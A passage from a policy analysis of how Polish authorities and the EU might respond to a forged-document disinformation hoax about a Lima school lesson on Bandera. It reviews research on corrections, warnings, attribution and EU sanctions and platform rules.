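Checks also help only if the editor would drop a story that failed them. The Ukrainian outlet Espreso, in *Engelgard, Raźny, Piskorski* (2025), describes *Myśl Polska* as a consistent source of pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian messages. This judgement is hostile and comes from a country with a stake in the matter, but a periodical with such fixed views on Ukraine was unlikely to call the Ukrainian embassy. The next newsroom, or the office of a politician whom a reporter had asked for comment, had a more realistic chance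 of stopping the story. An MEP's assistant could have emailed the embassy and advised the MEP to wait a day. The MEP could also have spoken about Bandera in general without mentioning Peru.

### What research says about corrections and warnings

Corrections generally make people's factual beliefs more accurate. Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks in simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to see a false claim, the claim followed by a fact-check, or neither. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while the false claims alone raised it by less than 0.07 points. Most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later.

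Carey and colleagues (2022) ran repeated surveys on COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that fact-checks reduced false beliefs at first, but the effect did not last, even when people saw more than one. A single statement about Lima in July might therefore have had little effect on someone who saw the story again in October.

Correcting a belief about one event may also leave political opinions unchanged. During the 2016 American presidential campaign, Nyhan and colleagues ran two experiments in which they corrected claims by Donald Trump. His supporters' beliefs about the facts became more accurate, but their opinion of him did not change. Polish readers would probably react similarly. Someone who accepts that the embassy had nothing to do with the lesson can still dislike Ukraine's treatment of Bandera for other reasons.

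*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 participants. Some people read corrections of claims that were new to them, and a control group saw neither the claims nor the corrections. A week later, those who had read the corrections did not believe the claims more strongly than the control group. This is reassuring for officials, who often worry that correcting a false story will spread it to people who have never heard it. But the participants had the whole correction in front of them, and a Pole who scrolls past a headline containing "Bandera", "school" and "embassy" may take in much less.

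Research on advance warnings has produced mixed results, partly because it covers two different kinds of warning. Some warnings teach people to recognise a method of manipulation. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) showed short videos of this kind as YouTube advertisements in a field experiment with about 22,600 users. When asked a test question within a day, users who had seen a video were about 5 percentage points more likely to identify a manipulation technique correctly.

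Other warnings concern a single claim, and these seem to work better after people have seen it. Brashier and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people true and false headlines, with a "true" or "false" tag before, during or after each one. A week later, tags shown after the headlines had reduced mistakes in judging them by about 25%, compared with roughly 9% for tags shown during reading and 6% for tags shown beforehand.

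The Polish government could warn newsrooms every June to expect forged documents and strange stories about Bandera before 11 July, the anniversary of the worst day of the massacres. The results from YouTube suggest that such a warning would help a little. But nobody in Warsaw could have warned the public about a school lesson in San Borja before it happened, so for the Lima story, a prompt correction aimed at the people who had read it was the better option.

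### Whether to stay silent, deny, correct or name the operation

In early July 2026, when the only known Polish article was in *Myśl Polska*, a small nationalist periodical, silence was defensible for both foreign ministries. A public statement would have told far more people about San Borja than the article had. Officials could still have written privately to the editor, or warned the national news agency in case someone offered it the story. But silence risks leaving the false version online unanswered, so that the next writer who searches for Bandera and Peru finds only that.

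In the foreword to a report on information warfare, NASK (2024) argues more broadly against silence, saying that Western countries ignored the threat for years and that their weak reactions encouraged Russia to attempt further operations. That may be true of invasions and cyberattacks, but it is less convincing for a hoax of this size, because the operators reported to a superior who wanted evidence of attention. A denunciation by a Polish minister would have given them strong evidence to report.

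The party with the most to lose can issue a denial quickly, without waiting for an investigation. But a bare denial depends on the public trusting the accused, and many of the people who believed this story did not trust Ukrainian diplomats. It was safer for the embassy to deny only its own involvement than to deny that the lesson took place. Anyone with the school's photographs could have disproved the broader denial, and people would then have had reason to doubt the embassy's true statement that it had not organised the lesson.

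A correction with evidence takes longer but gives sceptical readers something they can check. When Russian media falsely accused the same embassy of recruiting mercenaries for a Ukrainian brigade, the communications centre at Ukraine's foreign ministry pointed out that the embassy's website had no links to recruitment platforms, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Embassy in Peru does not recruit for AFU*. The evidence against the Lima school hoax was much stronger. After 17 July the embassy could have sent Polish editors the forged order, the Gmail address and Tupayachi's memorandum, and asked them to amend their articles. By then two months had passed since the lesson, but a late correction would still have been useful to anyone thinking of repeating the story.

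Naming the operation explains why someone forged a letter to Peruvian schools and alerts editors elsewhere to the method. Poland's government did this well in *Atak dezinformacyjny na Polskę* (gov.pl, 2020), in which officials explained step by step how hackers had put a forged letter on the website of the War Studies University. The letter, supposedly from the university's commandant, called on soldiers to rebel against American "occupying forces". The officials described the attack as consistent with Russian activity, a more careful claim than saying the Russian state had carried it out.

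Antoniuk notes that OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific organisation, but the summary of Dubrovsky's article for RFE/RL's Russian service attributes it to Russia's intelligence services. If a ministry made that claim and could not support it, critics could use the mistake to cast doubt on the well-documented evidence of the forgery too.

Attribution is also politically awkward when a rival politician has repeated the story. On 30 September 2026, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, Prime Minister Donald Tusk set up a Centre for Combating Disinformation and put Paweł Olszewski, a deputy minister for digital affairs, in charge of it. Olszewski had already singled out Braun, according to Do Rzeczy's *Olszewski stanie na czele nowego Centrum. Już wskazał Brauna i "Braci Kamratów"* (2026). The centre would be an obvious place to handle a case like the Lima school hoax, but Braun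 leads an opposition party preparing for an election and could present any finding by Olszewski as the government using a public body against a competitor. A statement from the centre would need to address only the forged order and say clearly that there is no evidence that Braun knew about it.

The Polish foreign ministry's best course was probably to stay publicly silent in early July and, once the Peruvian documents existed, send them to the editors concerned. A public correction would have been worthwhile if a large news outlet had taken up the story, or if an MEP had raised it in a written question or speech. After 8 October the operation was public, so the ministry had little to lose by publishing a short account with the evidence.

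### What the EU can do

The EU calls covert campaigns like Dark Clark "foreign information manipulation and interference". Its diplomatic service defines this as a mostly legal pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and that threatens political processes or values. Because the definition concerns behaviour, officials do not have to rule on which opinions are acceptable. Deceiving schools with a forged order fits the definition well, but an MEP's sincere opinion about Bandera does not, even if he formed it after reading a planted story.

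Since 2019, EU member states have been able to share warnings about such campaigns through a Rapid Alert System. Poland could have used it to circulate the Peruvian memorandum in July if officials there had known about the memorandum. The EU also has a delegation in Lima, which was well placed to hear of the embassy's complaint. It is not known whether either channel carried a warning.

EU governments can also impose sanctions. Rules they agreed on in October 2024 let them freeze the assets of people involved in Russia's destabilising activities abroad, including information manipulation, and ban them from entering the EU. They would have to agree unanimously on each name and defend the decision in court if challenged. OpenAI has not published the names of Dark Clark's operators. Governments could more easily sanction Politology's managers, but they could not base that decision on the Lima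 hoax without proof that Politology ran Dark Clark.

The EU banned the Russian state broadcaster Sputnik in March 2022, but Sputnik International's website was still accessible in Poland in December 2024, according to a document on the Polish government's site gov.pl. Bloggers reworked its material and cited it as opinion. A ban would have been even less useful against the Lima story, because it reached Poland through a Peruvian newspaper and a Polish periodical, neither of which the EU had any reason to ban.

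The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. The European Commission can fine a platform that fails to do so up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can therefore ask X how it deals with networks of fake accounts. The Act does not oblige X to delete a false but lawful post, and it gives the Commission very little power over an article on a small periodical's own website.

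The EU can do least when an elected member repeats a planted story. Under the EU treaties, nobody can prosecute or sue MEPs for opinions they express in the course of their duties. The European Parliament can lift members' immunity for other conduct, as it did for Braun in May 2025 so that Polish prosecutors could pursue him for attacking Hanukkah candles in the Polish parliament with a fire extinguisher. Repeating a false story in good faith is not a crime, so prosecutors would have no grounds to ask Parliament to lift his immunity in this case. Polish law punishes disinformation on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, but prosecutors would first have to show that he was working for one.

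The EU's courts have read Parliament's disciplinary rules narrowly. In 2018 the General Court annulled penalties against another Polish member, Janusz Korwin-Mikke, for offensive remarks he made in the chamber about migrants and women, because the remarks had not disrupted the sitting. A member who cited a school lesson in Lima would be in a much stronger position. Other MEPs could correct him in the debate, and the Commission could set out the facts if he submitted a written question. Giving Parliament stronger powers over what MEPs may say would be a mistake, because a majority could use them just as easily against members who were telling the truth.

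### Polish grievances and the charge of Russian influence

Many Poles suspect, with some reason, that talk of Russian operations is a way to avoid discussing Volhynia. UNN reports that Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications examined hostile comments on the page of the Ukrainian embassy in Poland and found dozens of identical messages, mostly from accounts with AI-generated photographs. The center concluded that the messages did not reflect what Polish society really thought. The accounts do sound fake, but the CBOS surveys leave little doubt that some of the hostility in Poland was real.

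The centre's examples of Russian messages also included the claim that Ukraine was to blame for the missile that killed two men in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022. Polish investigators concluded that it was a Ukrainian air-defence missile, fired during a Russian attack. A Pole who blames Ukraine is therefore not necessarily repeating propaganda, though one can fairly argue that Russia bears the responsibility.

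Senior Polish politicians had also made their case without relying on the Lima story. Do Rzeczy reported that on 29 June, three days before the first known Polish article about the school, Marcin Przydacz, an aide to President Nawrocki, said Ukraine would not enter the EU with Bandera, Shukhevych or Kliachkivskyi. Anyone who dismissed his complaint as a product of Dark Clark would be wrong about the dates and would give Poles a good reason to ignore the next warning about Russia.

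A government can still correct a false story without conceding anything about the past. A Polish minister could tell reporters that someone had forged the order to the schools and that Ukraine's embassy had no part in the lesson. He could add in the same statement that the UPA murdered tens of thousands of Polish civilians and that his government still objects to the military unit's name. All of this is true, and readers can accept what he says about the forgery and the embassy whatever they think of Bandera.

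The correction would probably persuade more people if it came from a critic of Kyiv. In experiments on a false rumour about Barack Obama's health-care reform, the political scientist Adam Berinsky found that corrections worked best when a Republican made them, since a Republican had nothing to gain from defending the law. Przydacz or Nawrocki would be in a similar position on the Lima story. Poles who shared their anger over the unit's name would have little reason to suspect them of covering up for Ukraine, and the two men could reject the forgery without softening what they had said about the UPA.
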